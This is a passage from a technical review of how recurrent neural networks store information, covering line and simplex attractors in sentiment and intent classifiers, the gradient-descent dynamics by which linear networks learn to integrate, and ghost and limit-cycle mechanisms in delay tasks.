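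The main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp. While it read 1,000 test reviews, two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in its hidden state, whereas an untrained LSTM's activity spread over many more dimensions. In the first two components, the state starts near the middle and moves towards one end with words such as "amazing" and towards the other with words such as "horrible". Neutral words hardly move it. The line along which the state moves may be a line attractor.

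| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The slow points form a line that runs in the direction of the readout weights | Search for slow points, starting from states the network visits | About 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸ lie along a curve, and its main direction matches the readout |
| Every slow point attracts nearby states and is marginally stable along the line | Run the network without input from randomly chosen states, and compute eigenvalues at the slow points | The state almost stops within a few steps; nearly all eigenvalues are below 1 in size, and a few are close to 1 |
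| Positive and negative words push the state in opposite directions | Compute the immediate effect of individual words at each slow point | The two groups push in opposite directions, and neutral words have much smaller effects |
| The network accumulates these pushes along the line | Compare the direction of the slowest mode with the direction of the line | The two overlap far more than random directions would |

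The first test is weak because the search starts from visited states that already lie close to a line. Alignment with the readout is also unsurprising, because only movement in the readout direction changes the prediction. The run without input is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the optimiser. The researchers also reconstructed the curve from each point's neighbours in the full state space. Positions along this curve agreed with positions in the plot, so the line is not an artefact of plotting in two dimensions.

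The other networks gave similar results, except the plain network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation and was less accurate than the bag-of-words model.

Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023) found further evidence that the networks are similar, but also found differences between designs. In *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, they trained one network to imitate the hidden states and outputs of a collection of classifiers, with an extra input that selects which one to imitate. Setting this input halfway between the values for two classifiers gave a working classifier with similar accuracy. They also found line attractors again in networks trained on IMDB. But the input values for GRUs and plain networks formed separate clusters, so the two designs process reviews in measurably different ways.

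### How much of a review survives

The slowest mode of the Yelp LSTM has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two have time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. By the end of such a review, the slowest mode retains e^(−175/1000), or about 84%, of the first word's contribution, and the next two retain about 17%. Other modes decay faster. The time constant of the slowest mode varies along the line, from hundreds to thousands of tokens. With a time constant of 300, only 56% of the first word's contribution would remain.

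A leak of this size does little harm because the prediction depends only on the sign of the total, which stays the same as the total shrinks towards zero. Early words count somewhat less than late ones, but at 84% against 100% this will rarely change the prediction. There is therefore little training pressure to bring the eigenvalue closer to 1.

The time constants also suggest that the line is not an exact continuum. Let θ be the position along the line, and let v(θ) be the distance the state moves in one step without input. The eigenvalue along the line is then 1 + v′(θ), where v′ is the slope of v. On an exact line attractor v is zero everywhere, so the eigenvalue is exactly 1. A time constant of 1,000 corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999 if the mode decays. If the eigenvalue were 0.999 along the whole line, then

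v(θ) = −0.001 (θ − θ₀),

and the line would have a single resting point, θ₀. Every other total would leak towards θ₀, losing 0.1% of its distance per token, like the one-unit memory with a weight of 0.999.

The search for slow points would not reveal this leak. In this study q is the squared speed divided by the number of units, so in a network of 256 units the threshold of 10⁻⁸ allows a speed of 0.0016 per token. A state at a distance of 1 from θ₀ moves at 0.001, so it counts as a slow point. The 500 slow points are therefore as consistent with a leaky line with one resting point as with a continuum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues claim only an approximate line attractor. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) extended the work to other tasks in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, and defined fixed points as states that stay approximately fixed for about the length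 of an average text.

Naiman and Azencot (2021) question whether the memory is one-dimensional. In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, they object that linearising around individual points describes the network only near those points. They trained a GRU of 256 units on IMDB and fitted a single matrix that predicts each hidden state from the one before, using all the states the network visited on 64 reviews. Four eigenvalues of this matrix have magnitudes above 0.99: 0.9999, 0.9965 and the pair 0.9942 ± 0.0035i. These correspond to time constants of about 10,000, 285 and 172 tokens. They conclude that the attracting manifold has more than one dimension, and they link two of the four modes to positive words and the other two to negative words.

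The disagreement with the 2019 study is smaller than it looks, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already found several slow modes and chose to analyse only the slowest. The fitted matrix also describes the network while it processes input, not while it runs without input. Naiman and Azencot padded every review to 1,000 tokens, and the state may barely move during long stretches of padding, which could by itself push the fitted eigenvalues towards 1.

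### What a word writes and where the network stores it

Near a slow point h*, a linear equation approximates the update. If Δh is the displacement from h* and x the input,

Δh(t) = J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t).

J_rec is the Jacobian used so far, which describes how the network carries its state forward. J_inp is the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, and it gives the immediate effect of a word. If the state starts at h*, repeating the equation over a text of T words gives

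Δh(T) = Σₜ (J_rec)^(T−t) J_inp x(t).

The final state is thus a sum with one term per word, and no term depends on any other word. The eigenvectors show what happens to each term. A matrix generally has two sets of them, right eigenvectors r, for which Jr = λr, and left eigenvectors ℓ, for which ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ. The contribution of a word that arrived k steps before the end is

Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐᵀ J_inp x),

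with one term for each mode a. The number in brackets measures how strongly the word writes to that mode. The factor λₐᵏ is the fraction that survives, and rₐ is the direction in which the network stores it.

Left and right eigenvectors can point in quite different directions. Take a network with two variables and the update

x′ = x + y and y′ = y/2.

Every state with y = 0 is a fixed point, so the x-axis is a line attractor with right eigenvector (1, 0). The quantity x + 2y never changes, because x′ + 2y′ = (x + y) + y = x + 2y. The left eigenvector is therefore (1, 2), and any state (x, y) converges to (x + 2y, 0). A push of (0, 1), perpendicular to the line, eventually moves the state 2 units along it. A push of (2, −1) initially moves the state 2 units along the line, but its effect decays to zero. Predicting what a network will remember therefore requires comparing the input with the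 left eigenvector, not just with the direction of the line.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues picked positive, negative and neutral words by their weights in a bag-of-words classifier, then computed how strongly each word writes to the slowest mode of the trained networks. The values were near zero for neutral words, and larger and of opposite sign for positive and negative words. This held at slow points all along the line, and the right eigenvector of the slowest mode pointed along it. A word therefore pushes the total in the same direction whether the review so far has been good or bad. With the mode's eigenvalue close to 1, a word's position in the review hardly matters either, so the network computes something close to a bag of words.

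The linear approximation is good for one step but not for a whole review. The researchers predicted each next state from the linear equation at the nearest slow point, and the typical error was about 10% of the length of the state vector. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task scored only about 3% below the LSTM, so the loss of accuracy came from the approximation and not from linearity. Since the slowest mode leaks only about 0.1% per token, a model with errors of 10% per token cannot predict how far a total will drift by the end of a review, even if the network quickly forgets most of the error.

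*Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* (2026) applies the same account to networks trained to judge causes. These networks have a separate line attractor for each question, and the left eigenvectors determine which inputs move the judgement towards "true".

### Negation, emphasis and position

A sum of word weights cannot capture how "not" changes the meaning of "bad" in "not bad". The 2019 study did not explain how the networks process such phrases. Its follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, measured how much this context matters by shuffling the words of each Yelp review. Shuffling lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to nearly that of a bag-of-words model. The other gated networks lost a similar amount, while the plain network lost almost no accuracy because it had never learned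 to use word order.

The mechanism was isolated using a small invented language with words worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, an intensifier that doubles the next word, and a negator that flips the sign of the next four. A GRU trained to output the running total developed a line of slow points, each with one eigenvalue close to 1. The intensifier and the negator pushed the state off the line instead of along it, and the state stayed off for as long as the word's effect lasted, which was one step for the intensifier and four for the negator.

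The GRU trained on Yelp works in a similar way. Words like "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, where the input Jacobian is different, so the next word has a different effect on the total. The researchers searched for such modifiers by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changes the input Jacobian, and "not", "never", "very" and "definitely" were among those that changed it most. A plane captures 96.2% of the variance of the states that modifiers lead to, with negators in one part of it and intensifiers in another. Displacements in the plane's two main directions decay with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so about 21% and 39% of them remain four tokens after a "not". The quick return to the line, which only corrects errors on an ideal line attractor, also limits how many words a negation applies to in this network.

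The follow-up provides the main causal evidence in this line of work. When the researchers removed the hidden state's component in the modifier plane at every step, the network stopped handling context but still added up the evidence from individual words. In the invented language, deleting a single fast mode abolished the intensifier's effect.

The evidence for the line is mostly correlational. The 2019 study measured directions and time constants but did not intervene on the line. Deleting the state's component along the line would prove little, because the readout is aligned with it and the prediction would vanish whatever the mechanism. A better test would be to push the state along the line in the middle of a review and check whether the prediction is still shifted by the same amount at the end.

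The follow-up also found that words at the beginning and end of a review count extra. The network's starting state lies far from the line, in a region where it acts like an intensifier for the opening words. Moving the starting state out of the modifier plane lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews, while removing a random plane had no effect. Later in the review, a word's effect on the readout starts large and settles to its lasting value over about 50 tokens, so the last few words still have extra weight when the review ends. Adding 50 blank tokens to every review removed this advantage and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews. The verdict almost always stayed the same over these 50 steps without input, but this is a lenient test of persistence because a total that decays towards the undecided point keeps its sign.

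Based on these findings, the researchers gave the bag-of-words model 400 modifier words whose influence fades exponentially, and special weights for the beginning and end of a review. Its accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, which closes about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. On this dataset, a running sum with short-lived corrections is almost as accurate as the full network.

### From a line to a simplex

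With more than two classes, the network needs more than one total. Aitken and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks to sort texts into N categories, such as news topics. Such a classifier computes a score yᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ).

Adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the classification, so with N classes only the N − 1 independent differences between scores matter. The slow points therefore form an (N − 1)-dimensional simplex, which is a line segment for two classes (the sentiment line), a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

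The pattern was clearest in an invented language that had one evidence word per class and one neutral word. With three classes, more than 97% of the variance lay in two dimensions, and each evidence word pushed the state towards its own corner of an equilateral triangle. The N − 1 rule held for up to 10 classes. Networks trained on real news articles and encyclopedia entries formed less regular triangles and tetrahedra. At each slow point of the three-class networks, only two modes lasted about as long as an average document, and both lay in the plane of the triangle. A mode whose time constant equals the length of the document keeps only 37% of the first word's contribution to the end. This memory therefore leaks more than the slowest mode of the Yelp LSTM, but it is still good enough to classify the text.

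The shape of the slow points depends on the kind of label. For star ratings from one to five, they formed a plane, not the four-dimensional space that the N − 1 rule would predict. The plane's two directions correspond roughly to how positive a word is and how strong it is, so one "horrible" has a different effect from several uses of "poor". When a text could carry several labels at once, such as "admiration" and "approval", the network had to keep a separate total for each, so N independent labels generally require N dimensions instead of N − 1. In a network trained on an artificial version of this task, the slow points formed a square.

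Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions from a table of how often each word appears in each class, without looking at the network. But strong L2 regularisation, a training penalty on large weights, reduces the number of dimensions, so the number also depends on how the network is trained. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations* reviews this work and describes the N − 1 result as consistent across several architectures when the classes are uncorrelated.

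Intent detection, the task of working out what a user wants from a short request, gave a different result. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small networks on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests with seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The N − 1 rule predicts six dimensions, but networks often solved the task with fewer. A search from more than 25,000 visited states, with q below 10⁻⁸, found only a few separate points:

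| Network | Stable points | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10 units | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain, 16 units | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU, 10 units | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU, 16 units | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the search found every stable point, the GRU with 16 units could not remember seven intents indefinitely, because without input its state would usually settle at one of three points. It doesn't need to, because the example requests are only five to seven words long, and at the end of a request the states form seven well-separated clusters. Training on such short requests does little to favor a lasting memory.

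The search may also explain part of the difference, since lowering q too far can make a continuous memory look discrete. The study gives the number of points but not the time constants along the paths between them, which would show whether a slow simplex is present.

*Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026) extends this study to ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in which almost 74% of the examples have the same intent. For the 16 intents analysed, nine principal components captured 95% of the variance, against the 15 dimensions of a full simplex. Common intents had their own regions of the state space, while most rare ones merged into a single dense region. The network never correctly identified requests about meals, which had only six training examples. N − 1 dimensions is therefore best read as an upper limit for mutually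 exclusive classes, reached only if the classes are distinct and the training data cover all of them well.

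## A linear network that learns to integrate its input

After training, the sentiment classifiers had one mode much slower than the rest, but examining a trained network does not explain how training produced that mode. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) worked out how such a mode forms in a network simple enough to analyse with pen and paper. They tracked the network through gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

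### The task

The network has N linear units, which means that no S-shaped function or threshold limits their activity:

dh/dt = −h + Wh + p x(t), y(t) = q · h(t).

The read-in vector p feeds a single input x into the units, the matrix W holds the recurrent weights, and the readout vector q turns the hidden state into an output y. The input is white noise, so its values at different times are uncorrelated. The output should match a leaky running total of the input, in which an input from t time units ago has weight e^(−c\*t). If c\* is 0, nothing leaks and the target is a perfect integrator.

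The response of the output to one brief pulse is called the network's filter, f(t). Because the input is white noise, the average squared error equals the squared gap between the network's filter and the target filter:

L = ∫₀^∞ [f(t) − e^(−c\*t)]² dt.

A mode of W with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−(1−λ)t), so its decay rate is c = 1 − λ and its time constant is 1/c. The mode is neutral at λ = 1, where feedback exactly cancels the leak and the Jacobian, W − I, has an eigenvalue of 0. To match the target, the network needs a mode with eigenvalue 1 − c\*.

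All the weights start as random numbers whose size is set by a parameter σ. The eigenvalues of W initially fill a disk of radius σ around zero, called the bulk. If σ is small, activity in every mode decays in about one time unit.

### Alignment

At first the output is close to zero, so the error is almost equal to the target itself. The recurrent weights hardly matter yet, and a pulse fades as e^(−t). Under these conditions the read-in and readout vectors drive each other's growth:

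dp/ds = q/(1 + c\*), dq/ds = p/(1 + c\*),

where s is training time. Adding the equations shows that p + q grows exponentially, and subtracting them shows that p − q shrinks exponentially. The two vectors therefore converge on a common direction, the average of their random starting directions.

Meanwhile the recurrent weights change at the rate

dW/ds = q pᵀ/(1 + c\*)².

The matrix q pᵀ has rank one, so it responds only to activity along p and produces activity only along q. Once p and q point the same way, training strengthens the feedback of a single pattern onto itself. This feedback adds one growing eigenvalue to W, which eventually leaves the bulk as an outlier.

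The wait before this escape depends only logarithmically on σ. With c\* = 0.2, cutting σ from 0.2 to 0.02 makes the wait about 70% longer.

The direction in this model is random, but noise inside the network can determine it. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) added random fluctuations to the units and found the same alignment, except that the weights grow more slowly along noisier directions and so align with the least noisy one.

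### Tuning

After alignment, the network's filter is approximately u² e^(−ct), where u is the common length of p and q and 1 − c is the outlier eigenvalue. Putting this filter into the loss gives

L(u, c) = u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c\*) + 1/(2c\*).

The first term is the total squared size of the network's own filter, the second measures its overlap with the target, and the third is the squared size of the target. Gradient descent on all the weights then reduces to two equations:

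dc/ds = u² [u²/(2c²) − 2/(c + c\*)²]

du/ds = −u [u²/c − 2/(c + c\*)].

(The unit of training time is twice as long here as in the alignment equations, which doubles the rates.) Both brackets are zero at the stable endpoint u = 1 and c = c\*, where the network reproduces the target exactly.

Bordelon and colleagues checked the theory on a network of 250 units with c\* = 0.2 and σ = 0.2. One eigenvalue left the bulk and moved to 0.8, closely following the predicted value of 1 − c, while the others stayed roughly where they were. Two numbers thus describe how the network's 63,000 weights change during training. The simulation computed the loss directly from the filter instead of sampling noisy inputs, so it does not test training on limited data.

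Fanthomme and Monasson (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already found that only one eigenvalue changes much when a linear integrator starts from small weights. They trained only the recurrent weights and kept the read-in and readout vectors fixed. Training on three-step sequences was enough to produce a network that integrated sequences of any length, because a single-mode network that gets the first few steps right has few ways to get later ones wrong. When the network had to track several totals at once, training produced one mode for each total.

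### A long plateau and a sudden fall

With all weights near zero, the loss is 1/(2c\*), or 2.5 for c\* = 0.2. It stays near this value for a long time because u grows at a rate proportional to u, and c changes at a rate proportional to u². At u = 0.02, the loss has fallen by less than 0.001.

The fall is abrupt because the equations contain powers of 1/c. As c decreases, the gradient gets steeper, so the memory lengthens faster the longer it already is. The effect is easiest to see if u is held at 1 and only c is trained. When c\* is close to 0, the first equation becomes dc/ds = −3/(2c²), and its solution from a starting value c(0) is

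c(s) = (c(0)³ − 9s/2)^(1/3),

until c reaches 0 at s = 2c(0)³/9. It takes 87.5% of this time for c to fall to half its starting value and only the remaining 12.5% to fall the rest of the way. The rate of change becomes infinite at the moment c reaches 0, and after that c stays there. The solution is therefore non-analytic: no single power series describes it on both sides of that moment. An ordinary stable endpoint would instead have c approach it ever more slowly. Bordelon and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit exists when u is trained too, and suggest that this model explains in miniature the plateaus and sudden improvements that others have seen in nonlinear networks.

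In some simulations c overshot the target and then recovered. Bordelon and colleagues attribute this to u growing beyond 1, but their equation gives the opposite sign. At c = c\* it reduces to

dc/ds = u²(u² − 1)/(2c\*²),

so c can fall below c\* only if u is still less than 1 when it arrives. From tiny initial weights with c\* = 0.2, u passes 1 while c is still about 0.27, and c settles without overshooting. For a target close to the perfect integrator, the equations can be solved for c as a function of u:

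c² = 1 − u²/2 + ln(1 − u²/2).

In this case c reaches its target, c\*, when u is only 0.93. It then falls about 13% below c\*, which makes the memory 15% too long, and climbs back as u rises to 1. The same steep gradient can thus cause both an abrupt fall and an overshoot.

### Why the line is detuned

After training, the activity still lies close to a line, but a stored value decays toward zero, the only fixed point. With c\* = 0.2, the feedback cancels 80% of the leak, so a value takes five time units to fall to 37% of its starting value, compared with one time unit in an isolated neuron. Bordelon and colleagues call this a detuned line attractor, because an exact line attractor would need the eigenvalue to be 1 instead of 0.8.

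Detuning is not a failure of training here. At u = 1 the loss simplifies to (c − c\*)²/(2cc\*(c + c\*)), which for c\* = 0.2 gives:

| Decay rate c | Time constant | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 18.4 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

The loss is higher when the memory lasts twice as long as the target than when it lasts half as long, and it is infinite for a perfect integrator, which retains all of the noise. This task therefore favours one particular time constant over an exact line attractor.

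Noise in the units can make the best time constant shorter than the target's. Vastola and Rajan held u and v, the sizes of the read-in and readout vectors, at 1 and found that training then settles at

c = c\* √(1 + n)/(2 − √(1 + n)),

where n is the variance of the noise. At n = 1 the memory is 2.4 times shorter than the target, and from n = 3 upwards training drives c to infinity, so the network remembers nothing. If training can also change the read-in and readout weights, the network avoids this by amplifying its input and shrinking its readout, which leaves the signal unchanged but suppresses the noise. A penalty on large weights limits this escape, and enough noise then drives the output to zero.

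Other tasks do reward an exact integrator. *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks* (Proca, Dominé and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks that run in discrete steps and produce one output at the end of a sequence. If every input counts equally, the best recurrent eigenvalue is exactly 1. But as with the one-unit memory, closing the last small gap to 1 reduces the error very little, and an eigenvalue above 1 makes activity grow without limit. Some drift therefore usually remains after training, as it does in networks that remember an angle.

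When σ is small, the activity of the untrained network already lies close to a line, because the input pushes it in only one direction, p. Training mainly changes how long the activity lasts along its line.

### Large initial weights

Gradient descent finds a different solution if the initial weights are large. Researchers call learning rich when the weights change enough to build new structure, as in the two phases above, and lazy when many tiny changes are enough to fit the task. In the lazy case the network learns to combine the modes it happened to start with. Bordelon and colleagues showed that this can work for the leaky integrator only if

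1 − σ < c\* < 1 + σ,

which means that the target eigenvalue, 1 − c\*, already lies inside the bulk.

The reason is that the target can be written as a sum:

e^(−c\*t) = e^(−t) Σₙ (1 − c\*)ⁿ tⁿ/n!.

In a random network, a signal that passes through the recurrent weights n times contributes the function e^(−t) tⁿ/n!, and each pass multiplies its strength by about σ. To match the target, training must therefore multiply the nth function by ((1 − c\*)/σ)ⁿ. If 1 − c\* is larger than σ, these factors grow without limit as n increases.

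For c\* = 0.2, lazy learning needs σ above 0.8. In a network with σ = 0.98 and a target eigenvalue of 0.7, training did not visibly move any eigenvalue. A perfect integrator would need σ above 1, which would make the initial network unstable, so lazy learning cannot produce one. The threshold is exact only for infinitely many units and infinitesimal weight changes. With 250 units, Bordelon and colleagues saw the recurrent weights change more as the target eigenvalue moved out of the bulk.

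A lazy network might fail the eigenvalue test for a continuous attractor, since it need not have one slow mode followed by a clear gap. A network can even do the task with no slow mode. Bordelon and colleagues constructed a chain in which each unit excites only the next one. Every eigenvalue of its recurrent weights is 0, so each unit's activity decays at the basic rate, but the signal takes time to travel down the chain and a suitable readout can combine the delayed copies. With c\* = 0.2, a chain of 50 units has a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. The approximate line attractor therefore results from gradient descent starting from small random weights, and the task does not require it.

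### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The theory of the linear integrator builds on an older explanation of why recurrent networks are hard to train. Gradient descent has to calculate how an earlier state affected a later one, and that effect is the product of the Jacobians of all the steps in between. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) illustrates this with a single linear unit. Its state after t steps is x₀wᵗ, so the derivative of that state with respect to the weight w is t x₀ wᵗ⁻¹. With x₀ = 1 and t = 100, the derivative is 0.003 for w = 0.9, 100 for w = 1, and about 1.25 million for w = 1.1.

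In a linear network, the contributions of distant events to the gradient vanish if the largest eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, and they can explode only if its magnitude is above 1. The slow mode that would carry a memory forwards also carries the error signal back, so a network that forgets quickly receives almost no signal from which to learn to remember for longer.

The leaky integrator avoids this difficulty because its target also depends on recent inputs. A slightly longer memory reduces the error at once and strengthens the signal from slightly older inputs, so a further increase also reduces the error. If the target depended only on the input from 20 time units earlier, the read-in and readout vectors would start growing at a rate of e^(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.83 for the leaky integrator with c\* = 0.2. In a related result, Proca and colleagues found that gradient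 descent learns the influence of late inputs faster than that of early ones, because the recurrent eigenvalue, which starts below 1, scales down the gradient from early steps.

Exploding gradients also limit training. Fanthomme and Monasson kept the target eigenvalue below 1 because training can temporarily push the network's eigenvalue past 1. The outputs and gradients then become very large, the next update overcorrects, and training may diverge. Pascanu and colleagues describe the error surface in such regions as a steep wall, where a gradient step can move the weights far away. Their remedy, gradient clipping, shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length while keeping its direction.

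Training a long memory is difficult even if the eigenvalue never exceeds 1. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, considered a unit with weight λ that receives white noise of variance 1, and calculated how sensitive its state h is to λ:

average of (dh/dλ)² = (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³.

This is about 264 at λ = 0.9 and about 250,000 at λ = 0.99. The unit uses the same weight at every step, so with a longer memory, the effects of a small error in the weight accumulate over more steps. The loss of Bordelon and colleagues follows the same cubic law: at u = 1, its curvature at the minimum is 1/(2c\*³). For training to remain stable, a memory that lasts ten times longer therefore requires gradient steps about a thousand times smaller. One solution is to train a different parameter that determines λ, chosen so that equal steps in it change λ less as λ approaches 1. Zucchet and Orvieto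 show that some recent architectures do this, and that gated networks have a similar feature.

Good memory does not guarantee a useful gradient in nonlinear networks. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* gives the example of a network with two stable fixed points, which can remember one of two choices forever. After a small change to an early state, the network returns to the same fixed point, so the gradient vanishes even though the memory remains, whereas a continuous attractor preserves both.

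### Beyond linear units

Without input, the fixed points of a linear network are either the zero state alone or a whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through zero. Every multiple of a nonzero fixed point is also a fixed point, so the network cannot have a ring of fixed points or several separate ones, like the eight memories of the flip-flop network. It also cannot have saddles that act as thresholds between memories. When a line attractor in a linear network is slightly detuned, the stored value leaks or grows as in the one-unit memory. In a nonlinear network, the drift can reverse direction along the line and leave a row of separate resting points.

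Even in linear networks, the description of learning as one escaping eigenvalue applies only to a target with one time constant. Bordelon and colleagues also trained networks to produce a damped oscillation, which requires a pair of complex eigenvalues. When training started from very small weights, two outliers emerged one after the other on the negative real axis, collided, and left the axis as a pair. When the target had three time constants, the outliers collided and separated more than once, and the theory does not predict those paths.

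Fanthomme and Monasson trained nonlinear integrators and found that they keep part of the linear solution. With ReLU units, whose activity cannot be negative, the hidden state lies on two half-lines that meet at zero. One group of units is active when the stored value is positive and another when it is negative, but the total input to each unit still varies linearly with that value. Units with a sigmoid response, which levels off at high and low inputs, integrated sequences of any length as long as the stored value stayed within the range used in training. They performed poorly when the target eigenvalue was too close to 1, possibly because of the shape of their response.

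## Networks trained to hold a response through a delay

A network that sees a cue and must respond only after a delay may, unlike the leaky integrator, gain nothing from a slightly longer memory until that memory spans the whole delay. Nonlinear networks still learn such tasks, often by forming a region where the state slows almost to a stop before moving on.

Most delay tasks require a network to store which of two cues appeared and track how much time has passed. Neither requires it to hold an arbitrary continuous value, such as an angle or a running total, because the cue is one of two options and elapsed time advances by itself. A network can therefore solve these tasks without an approximate continuous attractor, but they still show how training slows a network's dynamics and why training often fails.

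### The ghost of a fixed point

Sussillo and Barak's ghost had two variables, but the simplest model of such a slowdown has only one:

dx/dt = x² + r.

Here too, a stable and an unstable fixed point merge and vanish as r rises through 0. This change is a saddle-node bifurcation. (A bifurcation is a qualitative change in the dynamics when a parameter crosses some value.) For small positive r, the speed at x = 0 is only r. The time the state needs to pass from far on the left to far on the right is

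∫ dx/(x² + r) = π/√r,

which is 31 time units at r = 0.01 and 314 at r = 0.0001. The state spends 94% of that time within 10√r of the bottleneck.

The same equation describes ghosts in larger systems, as Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues showed in *Ghost mechanism* (2025). They consider a ghost that attracts in every direction except the direction of motion, so that nearby states converge to a single path. Let κ be the distance travelled along it, γ the speed at the minimum and β a measure of how sharply the speed rises on either side. The linear term vanishes at a minimum, which leaves

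dκ/dt = γ + βκ²,

the same equation with r = γβ. If γ is 0.001 and β is 1, the passage takes about 99 time units, whatever the size of the network.

### Why long delays need small learning steps

Dinc and colleagues trained this one-variable model on a delay task. The state starts at x = 0, and the output has to be 0 for a time T and then 1 for another T. The output switches to 1 when x passes a high threshold. From the middle of the bottleneck this takes half a full passage, π/(2√r), so the switch comes at the right moment if

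r\* = π²/(4T²).

The loss is the time during which the output is wrong, as a fraction of T:

L(r) = |1 − π/(2T√r)| for r above r\*/4, and L(r) = 1 below it.

Below r\*/4, the passage takes longer than the whole trial, so the output stays at 0. A small change in r does not affect the output, so the gradient is zero. Dinc and colleagues call this region a no-learning zone because gradient descent cannot leave it.

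The loss has a sharp corner at r\*, where its slope on the upper side is 2T²/π². The slope doesn't shrink as r approaches the corner, so gradient descent with a fixed learning rate α (the number that multiplies the gradient to give each update) overshoots and bounces around the best value. A single update from just above r\* moves r down by 2αT²/π². The no-learning zone starts 3r\*/4 below r\*, so an update can reach it if α is at least

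α\* = (3π²/16T²) × (π²/2T²) = 3π⁴/(32T⁴) ≈ 9.1/T⁴.

The critical learning rate scales as T⁻⁴, where T is the delay, so doubling the delay lowers it by a factor of 16. Summing the error over time instead of dividing by T changes the exponent from −4 to −5. In simulations with T = 100, learning stopped at the predicted critical learning rate.

Learning is abrupt because, in the same equations, the gradient is proportional to r^(−3/2), which makes it 32 times weaker at 10r\* than at r\*. Starting from 10r\* with very small steps, the loss takes about 98% of the training time to fall from 0.68 to 0.34 and only 2% to fall the rest of the way. Because r stays positive throughout, this sudden improvement happens without any bifurcation. The linear integrator's memory also lengthened abruptly.

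To test the theory on networks, Dinc and colleagues first used rank-one networks, whose recurrent weights come from just two vectors, so a single variable describes the activity. A network of 100 units formed a ghost as its loss fell abruptly, and it had one fixed point at every stage of training. With a higher learning rate, the same network crossed a saddle-node bifurcation into a state with a true resting point, output 0 for the whole trial and stopped learning. Networks without the rank restriction tolerated learning rates almost 100 times higher, but they also had a critical rate and could get stuck.

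This failure differs from the usual vanishing gradient. In one stuck network, most units were still in the responsive range of their tanh function. The gradient vanished because the output was saturated at the wrong value, so a slight change in the network's state would not have changed it. Making the output less sharp, so that it takes intermediate values, restores a small gradient. In a test with 100 rank-one networks, 48 ended in the no-learning zone, and they relearned the task after the researchers softened their outputs. Softening the outputs too much also prevented learning.

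### Slow points or a limit cycle

A network can also time its response with a limit cycle. The state starts on one side of a closed path and, half a period later, enters the region that triggers the response. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) compared the two solutions in theory and then trained more than 35,000 networks.

Their model of a limit cycle is x(t) = sin(2πrt), where r is now the frequency, and the output is 1 whenever x is negative. The response comes after half a period, 1/(2r), so the best frequency is 1/(2T). At frequencies below 1/(4T), the network never responds within the trial, which creates another no-learning zone. The best frequency is 1/(4T) above that zone, and the slope of the loss just above the best frequency is 6T, so the critical learning rate is (1/(4T))/(6T) = 1/(24T²).

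| Delay T | Critical rate for a slow point (9.1/T⁴) | Critical rate for a limit cycle (1/(24T²)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two rates are equal at a delay of about 15 time units, and at longer delays a limit cycle tolerates larger updates. The exact crossing point means little, because r is a speed in one model and a frequency in the other. The exponents still show that the difficulty of learning grows much faster with delay for slow points than for limit cycles. If the response period is much shorter than the delay, a slightly late response misses the period completely, and the exponents become −5 for slow points and −3 for limit cycles.

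Small networks behaved as the models predict. With a delay of 75 milliseconds and units that decay over 10 milliseconds, rank-two networks formed limit cycles at moderate to high learning rates and lines of slow points at the lowest rates. In one network with a delay of 150 milliseconds, a line of slow points held back the response after the first sudden drop in the loss. The line then bent into a curve and, later in training, closed into a limit cycle. During a trial, units fire one after another under both mechanisms. The two differ only after the trial, when the limit cycle repeats the sequence and the slow-point network settles into a constant state.

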